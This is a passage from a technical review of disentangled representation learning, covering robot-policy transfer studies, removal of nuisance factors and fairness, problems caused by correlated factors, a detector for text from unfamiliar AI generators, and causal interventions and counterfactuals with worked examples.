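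The advantage shrank when the images contained colours that were new to the encoder, and almost vanished on photographs. Half of the encoders had been trained with a much simpler technique, adding random noise to the images, partly to imitate the uneven lighting of the photographs. The noise made no difference on colours from the encoder's training images, but it substantially reduced errors on new colours and on photographs. With noise, the predictors located the cube in photographs to within 5% of its range in each direction, on average. This is what one would expect if the remaining errors come from the encoder's lack of robustness rather than from how its code is arranged.

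Dittadi and colleagues did not compare disentangled codes with equally informative entangled ones. In their models, DCI Disentanglement and MIG both correlated strongly with how accurately decision trees could predict the factors on ordinary test images. They measured transfer by the total error on the new images, not the increase in error over familiar ones. Some of the apparent gain in transfer may therefore be a general gain in accuracy that would also appear on images with familiar colours.

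### From predicting factors to moving the robot

Reaching a cube requires more than predicting its position. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used the same robot and images to train policies for two tasks, touching the cube and pushing it to a target position. They trained 240 VAEs, half with weak supervision, each encoding an image as ten coordinates. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs. The training data included eight cube colours for the encoders but only four for the policies. Each policy also received the joint angles directly, so it needed the encoder mainly for the cube's position.

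Many policies still performed well when conditions changed. In one test the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere, although the encoders and policies had been trained only on cubes. Every reaching policy brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average when the colours were familiar, and almost 70% still did when the colours were new even to the encoder.

Disentanglement did not explain which policies generalised. In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on colours that were new to the policy but known to the encoder. None correlated with success on colours new to both. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how well a neural network could predict the factors from each encoder, by comparing it with the five others that scored about the same.

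Among these robot studies, this result comes closest to comparing disentangled codes with equally informative entangled ones. Nai and colleagues matched their encoders by linear-probe accuracy, but the neural network in the robot study can also decode nonlinear codes, so its accuracy is closer to a measure of information alone. The result is still a statistical adjustment across models that differ in other ways.

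The policies were neural networks with no built-in preference for separate coordinates, so they may have failed to exploit them. To test this, the researchers repeated all the training with a Lasso-like penalty on the first layer's weights. The penalty generally improved performance on new colours, but with no clear link to disentanglement. This is less surprising because sparse learning has little benefit when a code has only ten coordinates.

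A small test of the encoder was the best predictor of how well the policies would handle a change such as new colours. Researchers train a small network to predict the factors from the frozen codes of labelled images, then measure its error on images with a similar change. Most of the correlation with the policies' success came from the cube's position and rotation. Learning to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as this factor prediction, so the test lets researchers choose an encoder with far less computation. Ordinary measures, such as reconstruction error on the training domain, were useful only when the images were familiar to the encoder. DARLA's measure of disentanglement also tested how well factors could be read under changed conditions, which may be why it predicted transfer.

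The researchers first tested 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, without retraining, and many succeeded. Success correlated with performance on unfamiliar colours in simulation and with scores on the small transfer test, most strongly when that test used real photographs. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped again. The researchers then picked 50 policies whose encoders scored well on the photographs and tested them on green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This figure overstates what a randomly chosen policy would achieve, because the researchers used labelled real images to choose the 50.

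Since every encoder in the study was pretrained and frozen, the results don't show whether pretraining beats learning the encoder and the policy together. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes that comparison for agents that learn a model of their environment. Only one pretrained encoder did well in both test environments under changed conditions, and in one environment the pretrained encoders did worse than encoders trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained encoders had been trained on large and varied image collections. The paper doesn't examine disentanglement, but its results are a reason not to assume that pretraining by itself produces good transfer.

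### Adapting an encoder from synthetic images

If the problem lies in the encoder, one remedy is to keep training it in the new domain. If the code already separates the factors, this training should need to change only parts of it. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) tests this with VAEs trained on one synthetic data set and then moved to another data set. It measures how well classifiers can predict the factors from the code before and after the VAEs are trained further. The classifiers use either the whole code or a single coordinate for each factor.

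Transfer worked best when the two data sets shared factors. For example, an encoder trained on coloured dSprites images needed no further training for a single coordinate to be enough to recognise the floor or wall colour in the rooms of Shapes3D. These colours fill much of the image, which probably made them easy to recognise. In another pair of data sets, the classifiers could still read the shared factors except orientation, but they did worse on colour, which was new. Further training improved colour recognition considerably from the whole code but much less from a single coordinate, so the encoder had apparently learned colour without dedicating a coordinate to it.

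That result fits poorly with the sparse-change argument, according to which the encoder should add one part and leave the rest unchanged. The paper concludes that disentanglement carries over between synthetic data sets and can partly carry over to real images. These comparisons are between one coordinate and the whole code, and between the same encoder before and after further training. They don't show how well an entangled code with the same information would have performed.

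### Grouped codes for robot actions

The most recent robot test uses codes that represent movements instead of scenes. A latent action model compresses what changed between two consecutive video frames into a short code, and a second network uses that code to predict the later frame. The model can learn from ordinary video because it needs no record of the robot's commands. Most such models use a single code, which mixes the movement of the camera, the arm and the objects. *GDLAM* divides the code into four groups of 32 numbers. Each group has its own bottleneck and a learned mask that limits which parts of the image it affects, and several penalties encourage the groups to differ.

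The grouped code scored 0.88 on DCI Disentanglement, compared with 0.60 for the best of five earlier models. The researchers then trained large policies, which take camera images and a written instruction, to predict the codes from video before learning real robot commands. On SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, policies given only 100 demonstrations each succeeded 66.7% of the time with the grouped code and 57.3% with the best earlier code. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, the rates were 94.4% and 92.4%.

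They also tested policies on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts at each of eight desk-tidying tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder. DreamDojo was the best earlier model in this test.

| Pretraining | One policy per task | One policy for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No latent actions | 69 of 160 (43.1%) | 47 of 160 (29.4%) |
| DreamDojo | 78 of 160 (48.8%) | 61 of 160 (38.1%) |
| GDLAM | 85 of 160 (53.1%) | 66 of 160 (41.3%) |

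The grouped code had seven more successes than DreamDojo in one column and five more in the other, differences that could easily be chance. Its lead over a policy with no latent actions is more convincing, especially when one policy had to learn all the tasks, but DreamDojo's undivided code also achieved most of that gain. The simulated results are stronger evidence that the grouped code is better.

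The higher success rates of policies that used the grouped code don't show that the grouping caused the improvement. According to three estimates of mutual information and a linear probe, the grouped code also carried more information about the robot's movements than any of the earlier codes, and a linear probe on it lost less accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. The paper fairly presents this as proof that grouping loses no information, but it also means that the rival policies learned from less informative codes, which alone could explain their lower success rates.

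The researchers trained codes that would have made a much better comparison. When they removed the penalty that keeps the groups in different directions, DCI Disentanglement fell from 0.88 to 0.61, about the level of the best earlier model. The code's information about movements fell by only 2% to 7% across the paper's two versions of this experiment. A policy trained on that code would have come close to isolating the effect of disentanglement, but the paper reports no policy results for it, in simulation or on the robot.

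## Filtering out nuisance factors

When a program has to recognise shapes, colour is a nuisance factor, which should not affect the answer. If colour has its own coordinate, a programmer can remove its influence in two ways. Write the code as (r_a, r_n), where r_n is the coordinate of the nuisance factor and r_a is everything else. The first way is to drop r_n and train the predictor on the rest, so that

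ŷ = g(r_a).

The second keeps an existing predictor g(r_a, r_n) and averages its output over the values that r_n can take:

ḡ(r_a) = Σ g(r_a, r_n) p(r_n).

Suppose a predictor gives a red object a 90% chance of being a square and the same object in blue a 70% chance. If half of all objects are red and half are blue, averaging over color gives 80% for both. For a continuous coordinate, the average is an integral instead of a sum.

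In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) list as the first advantage of disentangled codes that they make it easier to obtain invariance to nuisance factors, simply by averaging over those factors' coordinates.

The usual alternative to disentangling is to train the encoder to ignore nuisance factors, which requires deciding in advance what they are. A disentangled representation keeps factors such as colour and shape separate, so one program can discard colour while another uses the same representation and discards shape.

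Anyone who knows the direction of a nuisance factor can also remove it from a rotated code. In the rotated code of the small images, colour lies along v = (½, −½, ½, −½), and subtracting (r · v)v from a code r removes it. The large red square, (1, 2, 1, −2), and the same square in blue, (0, 3, 0, −1), both become (½, 2½, ½, −1½). Finding v requires some colour labels, a step that separate coordinates avoid. Deleting a single number from the rotated code would slightly damage every factor without removing any of them.

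### Invariance through compression

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, analyse nuisance factors with information theory. They call n a nuisance for a label y if it affects the input x but is independent of y. A code r is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(r; y) = I(x; y). It is minimal if, among all sufficient codes, it carries the least information about the input. For any sufficient code and any nuisance,

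I(r; n) ≤ I(r; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the information in the code beyond what the task needs. Suppose images vary only in shape and colour, with two equally common values each, and the task is to name the shape. A code that keeps both factors carries two bits about the image. The task needs only one of them, so the code can carry at most one bit about nuisances, which here is the colour. A code that keeps only the shape carries no information about nuisances.

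Achille and Soatto also prove that some nuisance always comes close to this limit. A sufficient code is therefore least sensitive to nuisances exactly when it is minimal. One can find such a code by minimising H(y|r) + β I(r; x), where H(y|r) is the remaining uncertainty about the label and I(r; x) is the information kept about the input. They show that adding noise during training and stacking layers both push a network towards codes that are less sensitive to nuisances.

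None of this requires disentanglement, because any one-to-one rearrangement of a minimal code is still minimal. Achille and Soatto treat independent coordinates as an additional property that makes classification simpler. Their method for achieving invariance also requires a known task, because only the task determines which information is unnecessary.

### Unfair predictions from independent factors

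Some of the most important nuisance factors are sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, which should not influence decisions about people. One standard of fairness, demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) prove that an accurate predictor can violate this standard even when the sensitive attribute is independent of the target.

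The counterexample has two independent binary variables, and the input is 1 only when both are 1. Suppose a camera shows a mark on an object only when the object has one and the light is on, and each is true half the time. If a mark is visible, the object has one. If none is visible, the chance that it has one is one in three, because the picture fits three equally likely cases and the object has a mark in only one of them. A predictor that reports a mark with these correct probabilities will do so two thirds of the time when the light is on and one third of the time when it is off. Its output therefore depends on the light, even though the light is unrelated to whether the object has a mark.

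No representation can help in this example, because a dark picture doesn't contain the missing information, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that disentanglement may not solve such cases. They hope it will help in milder cases, where the image contains both factors but the predictor fails to separate them. If one coordinate of the representation depends only on the target and another only on the sensitive attribute, the best predictor can ignore the second.

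They tested this with 12,600 existing models on seven data sets. For each model, they trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict one factor from the code, and treated another factor as sensitive. In total they trained more than 90,000 predictors. Nobody dropped a coordinate, because the setting assumes that the sensitive factor is unknown when the predictor learns. The unfairness score was

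(1/|S|) Σ_s TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)),

where S is the set of values of the sensitive factor and TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The camera example would score about 17%. On five of the seven data sets, some learned codes scored as high as 15% to 25%, even though all the factors were independent.

More disentangled codes gave fairer predictions on every data set by every disentanglement score except modularity, and DCI Disentanglement was most strongly linked to fairness. But codes that gave more accurate predictions also gave fairer ones, so informativeness might explain the link instead, as Nai and colleagues later objected. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each code with the five others closest to it in accuracy. The link between disentanglement and fairness weakened but mostly remained. The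 exceptions were the modularity score, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and several scores, including DCI and MIG, on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys.

The evidence suggests that disentanglement helps modestly, at least for tree-based models, which can easily ignore a factor that has its own coordinate. Without labels for the sensitive factor, a user can't measure fairness or disentanglement, but can measure accuracy. In a further test, the most accurate predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

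### Removing attributes after training

When labels for the sensitive attributes are available, a developer can assign each attribute its own coordinate and delete that coordinate later. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a VAE designed for this. Earlier fair representations could serve many tasks, but developers had to choose a single sensitive attribute before training. The VAE's code has one coordinate for each of several sensitive attributes and a block for everything else. The training objective rewards predicting each attribute from its own coordinate, and penalises dependence among those coordinates and between them and the block.

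Users can then drop any of the attribute coordinates or replace them with random noise. To prevent discrimination against a subgroup defined by two attributes, such as older women, they drop both coordinates. Users need the attribute labels only during training, which matters because laws often restrict collecting such data.

Creager and colleagues first tested the model on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. They removed the shape coordinate from the code and trained a network to predict an object's position from the rest. The difference in predictions between the two shape groups almost disappeared, with very little loss of accuracy. None of the comparison models reduced this difference by more than about 0.05. One of them used the same labels but had no penalty for dependence, so the labels alone don't explain the success.

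Results on real data were less clear. On a data set of 1,994 neighbourhoods, the task was to predict violent crime without relying on attributes such as the share of Black residents. The new model was generally more accurate than its rivals at the same level of fairness, but not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict whether the person wore heavy makeup, and neither the new model nor a β-VAE was consistently better.

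### When factors are correlated

In the neighbourhood data, the sensitive attributes were correlated with one another, as is normal in real data. Such correlations undermine the usual methods for learning disentangled codes. Suppose half of all objects are squares and half are discs, and that 95% of squares are red and 95% of discs are blue. The correct code still has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, but each carries 0.71 bits of information about the other, out of a possible 1.

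A penalty for statistical dependence therefore counts against the correct code. FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE have such a penalty, as does Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE, which penalises the squared covariance between each pair of coordinates. These penalties are zero for a different code whose first coordinate is the shape and whose second is 1 if the object has the usual colour for its shape and −1 if it doesn't.

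| Object | Share of images | Correct code (shape, colour) | Independent code (shape, usual colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 47.5% | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | 2.5% | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red disc | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue disc | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The second code keeps all the information, and its coordinates are exactly independent, because 95% of squares and 95% of discs have their usual colour. But finding the colour requires combining both coordinates.

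A third code stores the colour and whether that colour is the usual one for the shape. It does equally well on the penalty. But if someone drops the colour coordinate to build a shape classifier that ignores colour, the classifier can only guess, because the remaining coordinate carries no information about shape.

Correlation also means that dropping a factor's coordinate may not make predictions independent of that factor. With the correct code, a shape classifier that never receives the colour coordinate and makes no mistakes will label 95% of red objects as squares, but only 5% of blue ones. This violates demographic parity, and closing the gap would require the classifier to make mistakes about shape. A developer therefore has to decide whether predictions should only avoid using the nuisance factor or also be uncorrelated with it. Colour is not a nuisance here by Achille and Soatto's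 definition, because it is informative about shape.

### Evidence from thousands of correlated models

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem arises even without an extra penalty. An ordinary VAE generates images from a code whose coordinates are drawn independently. If it drew shape and colour independently, a quarter of its images would be blue squares, compared with 2.5% of the data. Under the assumptions of the proof, such a model can match correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled.

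They then trained 4,260 models on versions of the standard data sets altered to correlate one pair of factors. On Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two factors in the codes of models trained without labels. Higher scores mean more entanglement.

| Images | Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical other pair, strong correlation |
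|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, but in the same direction on all three. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, with size and angle increasing together, and another captured deviations from it. This is the continuous counterpart of the "usual colour" code. Ordinary disentanglement scores, averaged over all factors, did not reveal the problem. Predictions of one correlated factor also became more unfair with respect to the other as the correlation increased.

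Träuble and colleagues tested two remedies. The first uses a few labels to correct a model after training. They found the two coordinates that mixed the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the true factor values, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. The entanglement score for strongly correlated Shapes3D images fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. Linear regression failed when the factors were mixed across more than two coordinates or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A small neural network could help in those cases.

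The other remedy is weak supervision with pairs of images, as in the robot-finger study. Models trained this way often got a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was, and unfairness fell sharply. The table of squares and discs shows why pairs help. Changing a red square into a red disc changes one number in the correct code but both numbers in the independent code, so a model that has to represent the difference within each pair as a single change won't learn the independent code. This works even if the factors stay correlated across the whole dataset. But pairs can be impossible to collect for sensitive attributes, since nobody can photograph the same person with only their ethnicity changed.

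### Independence within groups

Penalising dependence between parts of the code can remove information about the factors even when every factor is labelled. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors share information and training forces their parts of the code to be independent, at least one part must lose information about its own factor. For example, if one coordinate fully determines shape and another fully determines colour, the coordinates must share at least as much information as shape and colour do.

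They propose a weaker requirement, that the parts be independent once either factor is known:

I(r₁; r₂ | z₁) = 0 and I(r₁; r₂ | z₂) = 0,

where r₁ and r₂ are the parts of the code for factors z₁ and z₂. The correct code for the squares and discs meets both conditions. Among squares, for example, the shape coordinate never varies, so it carries no information about the colour coordinate. The "usual colour" code fails the second condition. Among red objects, its second coordinate is 1 for every square and −1 for every disc, so each coordinate determines the other.

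Funke and colleagues first compared the requirements on a problem they could solve exactly. Two factors have a correlation of 0.8, and each produces one noisy measurement. A linear model has to recover both factors from these measurements. The test data has the same noise, but the factors are uncorrelated.

| Requirement | Variance explained, training data | Variance explained, test data |
|---|---|---|
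| Accurate predictions only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accurate predictions, independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accurate predictions, parts independent once either factor is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained only for accuracy, the model estimates the first factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other. The second measurement helps compensate for noise in the first, but only while the two factors are correlated. Requiring full independence makes the model subtract 0.46 times the other measurement, which lowers accuracy in every setting. Requiring conditional independence makes it use only each factor's own measurement. This lowers accuracy on the training data by one percentage point, but accuracy does not fall when the correlation disappears.

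For images, Funke and colleagues impose the requirement with a second network. They take images that share a label, such as all the smiling faces, and swap the other parts of their codes at random. The second network is trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the encoder is trained to make this impossible. On CelebA photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women did not, a classifier trained only for accuracy misclassified 49% of the men who weren't smiling. Adding the conditional requirement reduced the error rate to 25%.

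The method needs labels, although not every image needs all of them, and it works only for factors with separate categories. Users also have to know which correlations to ignore. Ignoring a correlation that will persist reduces accuracy for no benefit.

### Measuring codes for dependent factors

Correlated factors also distort the scores. In *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024) give the example of strawberries, which are usually red, and bananas, which almost never are. A coordinate that identifies the fruit inevitably carries information about colour, so it isn't modular under the usual definition. They instead call a coordinate modular if, once its own factor is known, the other factors provide no more information about it. Similarly, they call a factor compact if, once its own coordinate is known, the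 rest of the code provides no more information about the factor.

They tested existing scores on artificial codes that stored each of three factors in its own coordinate, plus one coordinate of pure noise. When the factors were independent, the code's DCI Disentanglement was 0.99. When the third factor was the average of the other two, it fell to 0.10, although each coordinate still depended on its factor in the same way. MIG fell from 0.83 to 0.64. The FactorVAE score had the opposite fault and stayed at 1 even for codes that mixed dependent factors. The new modularity score was 0.999 for the unmixed code in both cases. A third factor that the other two determine completely is an extreme case, but it shows that a low DCI score on correlated data doesn't prove that a code is entangled.

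A more realistic test used handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with colours that depended on the digit. For instance, 80% of zeros and ones had a black background, but only 20% of twos and threes did. Almudévar and colleagues used labels to train a VAE to store the digit, its colour and the background colour in one number each, and the handwriting style in 61 others. A linear classifier could read the digit from its single number with 99.25% accuracy and both colours without error. Changing the three numbers separately produced every combination of digit and colours. Yet the standard compactness scores were far below their maximum.

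The improved definition of modularity covers only the listed factors, so a modular coordinate can still vary with unlisted nuisances. The digit's coordinate, for example, could vary with handwriting style. Almudévar and colleagues prove that a coordinate that is minimal in Achille and Soatto's sense is both modular and unaffected by these nuisances. The new definitions treat all dependence alike, whether one factor causes another or both have a common cause.

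### Detecting text from unfamiliar generators

For programs that detect AI-written text, each language model's style is a nuisance factor. Detectors tend to learn the habits of the models in their training data and then fail on text from others. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate the general signs of AI writing from each model's style.

Their detector passes a text through BERT, an older language model that turns text into vectors, and then through two branches. One learns to tell AI text from human text, and the other to identify the generator. A bottleneck limits the information in each branch, as in Achille and Soatto's account. Training also disturbs each branch's code with statistics from the other's, so that neither relies on details the other could change. In a final training stage, each encoder learns to make its code useless to the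 other branch's classifier. The detector then classifies the text using only the first branch, which amounts to dropping the generator's part of the code.

Pu and colleagues used 20 language models from seven families and withheld one family at a time from training. The table gives accuracy on the withheld family. The best rival is the most accurate of seven other methods, including BERT itself.

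| Withheld family | BERT alone | Best rival | Two-branch detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The detector was the most accurate in every case, by 0.3 to 5.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of up to 24.2 points comes from a comparison with a much weaker detector on the GLM family. All 20 generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current models.

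The comparison with BERT doesn't isolate the effect of separating the branches either, because the bottleneck and the disturbances could make a detector more robust on their own. Among AI-written texts, the detection code should not reveal which model wrote them. But across all texts, the two factors are dependent, because any text with a generator is AI-written. By the argument of Funke and colleagues, separating them completely would therefore remove some of the information needed for detection.

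## Interventions and counterfactual questions

The last two benefits that Locatello and colleagues list involve hypothetical changes: interventions, which set one variable from outside, and counterfactual questions about a particular image. A disentangled code looks well suited to both because a program can change the number for colour and leave the others alone. This is enough unless the factors affect one another, in which case the program also needs information about which factor causes which.

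### One object, three answers

A structural causal model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. It is a list of assignments

V_j := f_j(PA_j, U_j), for j = 1, …, d,

where PA_j stands for the direct causes of V_j, and the noise term U_j stands for everything else that affects V_j. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the causal links contain no loops. An intervention replaces one assignment, for example with a constant, and leaves all the others in place.

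Suppose that larger objects in a set of images tend to be brighter, with size S and brightness B related by

B = 2S + U,

where U averages zero and is independent of S. One object has S = 3 and B = 7, so a disentangled code stores it as (3, 7). Changing its size to 1 can mean three different things.

| Request | New brightness | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the size and nothing else | 7 | Separate coordinates |
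| Set the size to 1 and let the effects follow | 2 on average | The causal link as well |
| Work out how bright this object would have been at size 1 | 3 | The link and this object's noise |

The edit makes the object small and keeps its brightness the same. In causal terms, it sets both variables at once. Someone using a photo editor probably wants this edit. A program given the directions of the two factors could make the same edit in a rotated code.

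The counterfactual differs from the average because this object was brighter than most objects of its size. The calculation takes three steps, which the causality literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Recover the object's noise from what was observed: U = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1.
2. Replace the assignment for size with S = 1.
3. Compute the brightness with the same noise: B = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

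The direction of the link matters too. Size affects brightness and not the reverse, so dimming the object to B = 2 would leave its size at 3, even though most objects with that brightness are much smaller. A program cannot determine this direction from the pair (3, 7) alone.

### Independent codes for dependent factors

The correct code (S, B) can't have independent coordinates, because size affects brightness. If S and U are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance, S and B have a correlation of about 0.89. Penalties on dependence therefore disfavor this code, as they did when the factors were merely correlated. But here, using the independent codes also leads to wrong answers about causes.

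Two codes with independent coordinates fit these data equally well. One stores the size and the noise, (S, B − 2S), and represents the object as (3, 1). The other stores the brightness and the part of the size that can't be predicted from it, (B, S − 0.4B), and represents the same object as (7, 0.2). Lowering the brightness in the second code from 7 to 2 changes the object's size from 3 to 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 = 1, so this code implies that dimming an object shrinks it.

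The first code does better, because changing its first number from 3 to 1 gives the correct counterfactual brightness of 3. But its second number isn't brightness. It equals 1 for both the original object and the smaller, dimmer one, so anyone who uses it to read or set brightness will get wrong results.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, describe the general problem. Any structural causal model without loops can express its variables through the independent noise terms, so a code made of the noise terms explains ordinary data as well as the causal variables do. Interventions distinguish the two. If an experimenter sets every object's brightness to 5, the second coordinate of (S, B) becomes constant and the first varies as before, whereas the noise coordinate becomes 5 − 2S and now depends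 on size. A weaker intervention that only changes the spread of U doesn't help, because the noise code stays independent throughout.

Although training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked for correlated shapes and colours, such pairs can mislead a learner here. If someone shrinks the object and its brightness changes as a result, both numbers in the correct code change, from (3, 7) to (1, 3), but only one changes in the noise code, from (3, 1) to (1, 1). A learner designed to find a single change will therefore select the noise code.

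### Robustness to interventions

In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) avoid this difficulty by limiting which factors count. They call a data-generating process disentangled if no factor causes another, though factors may share causes. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in some colours. Size and brightness in the example above wouldn't qualify.

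For factors that do qualify, they ask how far a coordinate moves when someone changes factors it isn't supposed to represent. Selecting the red objects in the printer's output would also select the shapes it prints in red. Painting every object red changes no shapes, and their score measures the effect of painting. With z for the coordinate, g for the factor it represents and h for the other factors, the interventional robustness score is

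1 − E_g[max_h |E(z | do(g)) − E(z | do(g, h))|] / D,

where "do" marks values set from outside and D is the largest distance between the coordinate and its overall mean. A score of 1 means that the other factors never move the coordinate.

Suppose a coordinate equals size + 0.25 × position, with both factors running from −2 to 2. At any fixed size, position can move the coordinate by up to 0.5 in either direction. The coordinate's largest distance from its mean is 2.5, so its robustness score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. If the two factors vary equally and independently, position accounts for only about 6% of the coordinate's variance, so it would barely affect scores based on average information. If three factors had this effect instead of one, their worst-case effects would add up and the robustness score would fall to 0.57.

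Researchers can estimate the score from ordinary labelled images, without performing any interventions. Because the factors don't cause one another, researchers can compare images with a given factor value and weight the other factors by how common their values are overall. Suter and colleagues computed the score for five models on a standard benchmark of simple shapes.

| Model | Interventional robustness | DCI Disentanglement | Informativeness |
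|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The β-TCVAE ranked first for robustness and last on the other two measures. It used few of its ten coordinates, and its designers had not treated shape as a factor when they tuned it, so the table doesn't rank the methods fairly. The individual coordinates are more informative. One DIP-VAE coordinate followed the object's size almost linearly and ranked in the top 18% of all 50 coordinates on the DCI measure. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the object's position or orientation could change its value a lot.

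The robustness score therefore reveals faults that don't show up in the averages. However, this experiment didn't test the score's causal part. The benchmark contains every combination of factors equally often, so selecting red objects gives the same result as painting objects red.

### What interventional data can identify

Unlabelled images alone can't determine the underlying factors, as the impossibility theorem established, or the causal links between them. Several theorems describe how much more a learner can determine with data from experiments. In these theorems, the learner receives separate collections of images, each produced after someone has intervened on the factors.

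In the simplest case, the factors affect one another linearly and the measurements are weighted sums of the factors. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that one intervention on each factor is then enough to determine both the factors and the model that links them. If any factor lacks an intervention, different models can fit all the data.

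*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows any dependence among the factors but requires the image to be a polynomial function of them. The argument has two steps. In the first, the learner trains an encoder together with a polynomial decoder of the same degree as the true one. Suppose both decoders have degree two and a learned coordinate is a quadratic function of a single true factor. The learned decoder's squared term would then have degree four in that factor, but the true decoder has no such term. The learned code can therefore only be a linear mixture of the factors, plus a constant.

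The second step uses the interventions. Suppose the mixture is (S + B, S − B), and one collection contains objects whose brightness an experimenter has set to 5. Size still varies in that collection, so the only combinations of the two numbers that stay constant are multiples of their difference, 2B. The learner isolates brightness by finding a combination that stays constant. This doesn't require information about which factor the experimenter fixed, or at what value.

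This worked very well on artificial polynomial data. The test score was the average correlation between the learned coordinates and their matching factors, where 100 is perfect. It rose from 60–80 after the first step to 95–100 after the second. Pictures of two balls were harder, because a graphics program doesn't draw them with a polynomial. The score was only 33–43 with one intervention per ball coordinate. It rose to 77–88 with five and improved little more with nine.

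Real-world interventions often weaken the link between factors without cutting it. Ahuja and colleagues show that such interventions can still help if they let the affected factor take its full range of values, whatever values the other factors take. For example, the position of one ball may normally restrict where a second ball can be. An intervention meets the condition if it lets the second ball reach any position, even if some positions remain more likely than others. The guarantee is weaker than when the link is cut, because a learned coordinate may still mix some of the factors.

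von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the restrictions on the shape of the functions. For two factors, ordinary data and one intervention on each are enough, apart from finely tuned coincidences between the normal and altered mechanisms. For more factors, their proof requires two different interventions on each one, and the learner has to know which two collections share a target, though not what the target is. They suspect that one per factor would do.

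This generality requires several other assumptions. The learner must know how many factors there are, and no hidden cause can affect two of them. Each intervention must completely cut one factor off from its causes. The image must contain no noise and must determine every factor. In a test on artificial systems with two factors, models with the correct causal links and intervention targets recovered the factors almost perfectly, and models with the wrong ones didn't. But the method tries every possible set of links, which becomes impractical even for a moderate number of factors.

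Success would still leave the scale of each factor undetermined. A learned coordinate might store the cube of the size, and "set the size to 1" has no meaning for a program that lacks this information. As von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge, such a code can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention, though it preserves how strongly one factor influences another. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a more basic objection with a case in which the usual assumptions hold and the data determine the model up to order and scale, yet the model isn't valid for interventions. Relying on an identified model for interventions therefore takes further assumptions.

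### Why counterfactuals need more

Even unlimited experiments leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose that U is as likely to be positive as negative, with the same spread on both sides, and consider a rival to the brightness model:

- for sizes of 2 or more, B = 2S + U, as before;
- for sizes below 2, B = 2S − U.

Flipping the sign of U doesn't change how often each value occurs, so both models predict the same distribution of brightness at every size an experimenter might choose. But the object with S = 3 and B = 7 has U = 1 in both models, and at size 1 the original model gives it a brightness of 3 while the rival gives 1. In the rival model, whatever makes an object unusually bright when large makes it unusually dim when small. Experiments that observe each object at only one size can't rule that out.

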